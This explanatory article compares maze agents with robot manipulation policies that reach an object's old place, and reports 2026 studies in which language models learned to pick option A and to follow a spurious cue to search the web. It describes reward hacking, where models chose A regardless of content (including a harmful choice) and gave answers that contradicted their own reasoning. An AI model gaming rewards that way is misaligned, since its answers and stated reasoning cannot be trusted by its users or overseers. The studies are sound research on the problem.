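In a separate test, the team moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and left the old places empty. They ran ten episodes per position. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the object and, in brackets, how often the arm completed the task.

| Distance moved | Positions | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
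| Under 20 cm | 4 | 42.5% (10%) | 80% (17.5%) | 100% (47.5%) |
| 20 to 30 cm | 4 | 0% (0%) | 50% (0%) | 55% (57.5%) |
| Over 30 cm | 10 | 0% (0%) | 3% (0%) | 24% (6%) |

(An arm can complete the task after first closing somewhere else, which is why one of the bracketed figures is higher than the figure before it.)

An arm that goes to the old place could be credited with reaching a nearby object, since the scoring assigns each closing of the gripper to the nearest object. This seems to have been rare. In roughly 30,000 counted reaches in the study's main tests, the gripper was typically about 2 cm from the object's centre, and it was more than 15 cm away in only 0.2%.

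Episodes with the same object and position tended to end the same way, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent episodes. π0-FAST's 3% comes from three successful reaches, all for the bowl at one position 31 cm from its original one. When objects were moved more than 30 cm, π0.5 often reached the wine bottle but never the cream cheese. However, a larger test of π0.5 with ten grocery items confirms the decline with distance. The model reached 179 of 200 objects moved less than 20 cm, 16 of 143 moved 20 to 30 cm, and none of 246 moved further.

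Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policies use the camera mainly to adjust a movement they have already begun. The part of π0.5 that plans movements responds strongly to the object when the gripper is near it, and less strongly as the gripper gets further away. An arm heading for the object's old position could therefore correct its course if the object were a few centimetres away, but not if it were across the table. Similarly, the mouse in the maze reached the cheese less often the further the cheese was from the corner.

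### Three reasons for returning to the old place

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may not have detected it, and its behaviour alone can't show whether it did. The robot study looked for evidence of detection inside the networks by measuring attention. These networks divide their input into pieces, such as words and small patches of the image, and attention is how much each piece draws on each of the others. In π0.5, the words naming an object drew on the patches showing it 6.4 times as much as on an average patch, even after the object had moved. In the four other policies where the team measured this, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

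Attention shows which information is available but not whether the arm uses it, so the team blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the movement directly or through the image patches that match the named object. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the swapped object in 29 of 200 episodes, not counting the two ambiguous tasks. Blocking the route through the image lowered this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked.

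π0.5 uses the object's position, but the direct route usually sends the arm to the object's old position. Demonstrations with the object in its usual place did not train the network to favor either route, because both produced the same movement.

This led to a correction that needs no further training. The network produces its movements by starting from random numbers and changing them in ten small steps. At each step, the correction replaces the network's proposed change v with

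v + 5·g − d,

where g is the part of v that disappears when the image route is blocked, and d is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. Over all ten swapped-object tasks, this raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The team had chosen the factor 5 partly on some of the same tasks. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that choice, the gain was smaller but still large, from 18.2% to 42.5% for reaching and from 13.9% to 28.2% for success.

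The correction helps to separate three reasons for the same mistake:

- **The network doesn't locate the object.** The words "BBQ sauce" drew no more attention to the sauce than the names of other objects did. After the swap, π0.5 never reached it, with or without the correction. The whole of π0 seems to have this problem, and blocking its direct route did not help.
- **It locates the object but follows the instruction's usual place.** π0.5 never reached the swapped milk in 50 episodes. With the correction, it reached the milk in 46.
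- **It corrects towards the object too weakly.** For objects moved more than 30 cm, the corrected policy reached half. When the team replaced g with a push towards the object's true position, it reached 81%.

The last result also limits the team's claim that such failures do not necessarily mean that skills are missing. The push raised the rate of reaching the object from 50% to 81%, but task success only from 13% to 18%, so getting the gripper to the object was evidently not enough at those distances.

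Strengthening the influence of the whole instruction can make the habit worse. When the team tried an existing method that does this, π0.5 reached the swapped soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21, and mostly picked up the butter now in the soup's old place.

Each policy in the study is a single published network, so these results don't show how often the same training would produce the same habit. But the team found that the difference between π0.5 and the two older π policies existed before all three trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations.

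### Correct answers that are always option A

Language models can learn a positional habit for where an answer appears in a list of options. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always at A. The reward was correct for every training question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained a comparison group on the same questions with the options shuffled.

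They then tested both groups on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A about 99% of the time, compared with 33% after shuffled training. Its accuracy was 26%, compared with 67% after shuffled training. Always choosing A would get about a quarter of the shuffled questions right, the same as chance. Llama 3.1-8B also chose A 94% of the time, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so size alone doesn't explain which models did so.

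The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so their wrong answers can be checked for capability failure in a way that a maze agent's can't. In one example, the model correctly works out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which is option D, but answers A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a check of the final number in the reasoning found this mismatch in 19% of all answers, while a second language model acting as judge found it in 66%. By either count, some wrong answers came from models that could still do the arithmetic.

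The habit carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions from fields such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when the same words were option B. Swapping the options is a simple moved-object test, and it shows that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

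The team then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely on the maths questions, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose option A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Similarly, a maze agent retrained with moved cheese could do well in its new training mazes and still keep the corner habit elsewhere.

This experiment closely resembles the fixed-corner maze. Option A corresponds to the corner and the correct answer to the cheese, and in both experiments the two always coincided during training. The main difference is that a language model is given all the options and needs no route to any of them. The models had also learned a great deal before this training, whereas the mouse started with a random network. The team did not vary the share of training questions with the correct answer elsewhere, so there is no threshold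 to compare with the maze's.

### A misleading cue for web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, varied the strength of a correlation, but with a cue instead of a position. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In training, the factual questions, which called for a search, came with an instruction to put the final answer between two tags, though this formatting had no bearing on which tool was needed.

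The team then gave the model new maths problems with and without the formatting instruction. When the instruction had appeared only with factual questions in training, it raised the rate of web searches on one set of maths problems from 1.7% to 23.4%. The increase was about 12 percentage points when 90% or 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual. At 70% there was no increase, and at 60% and 50% it was about 1 and 2 points, no more than chance would explain.

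The model therefore stopped following the cue when the share of counterexamples reached somewhere between 20% and 30%, whereas agents in the maze gave up the corner when the cheese was moved in about 10% of levels, and gave up the dish at about 1%. One possible reason is that a mouse that goes to the corner usually gets no cheese, while a model that makes a pointless search can ignore the result and still earn the full reward. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each search that another language model judged unnecessary, the effect of the cue disappeared even at a correlation of 100%.

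The threshold is uncertain because it comes from one cue and one model, with a single training run at each level. Other cues had very different effects. A label that looked like a web index raised searches by 39 points on an easier set of maths problems. Labels that looked like computer code raised searches by at most 3.5 points on the same factual questions.

In the mazes, the closest parallel to the formatting instruction is the dish that always lay beside the cheese, because both are markers that can appear anywhere. But the dish was a rival destination, while the instruction only changed which tool the model used to reach an answer.
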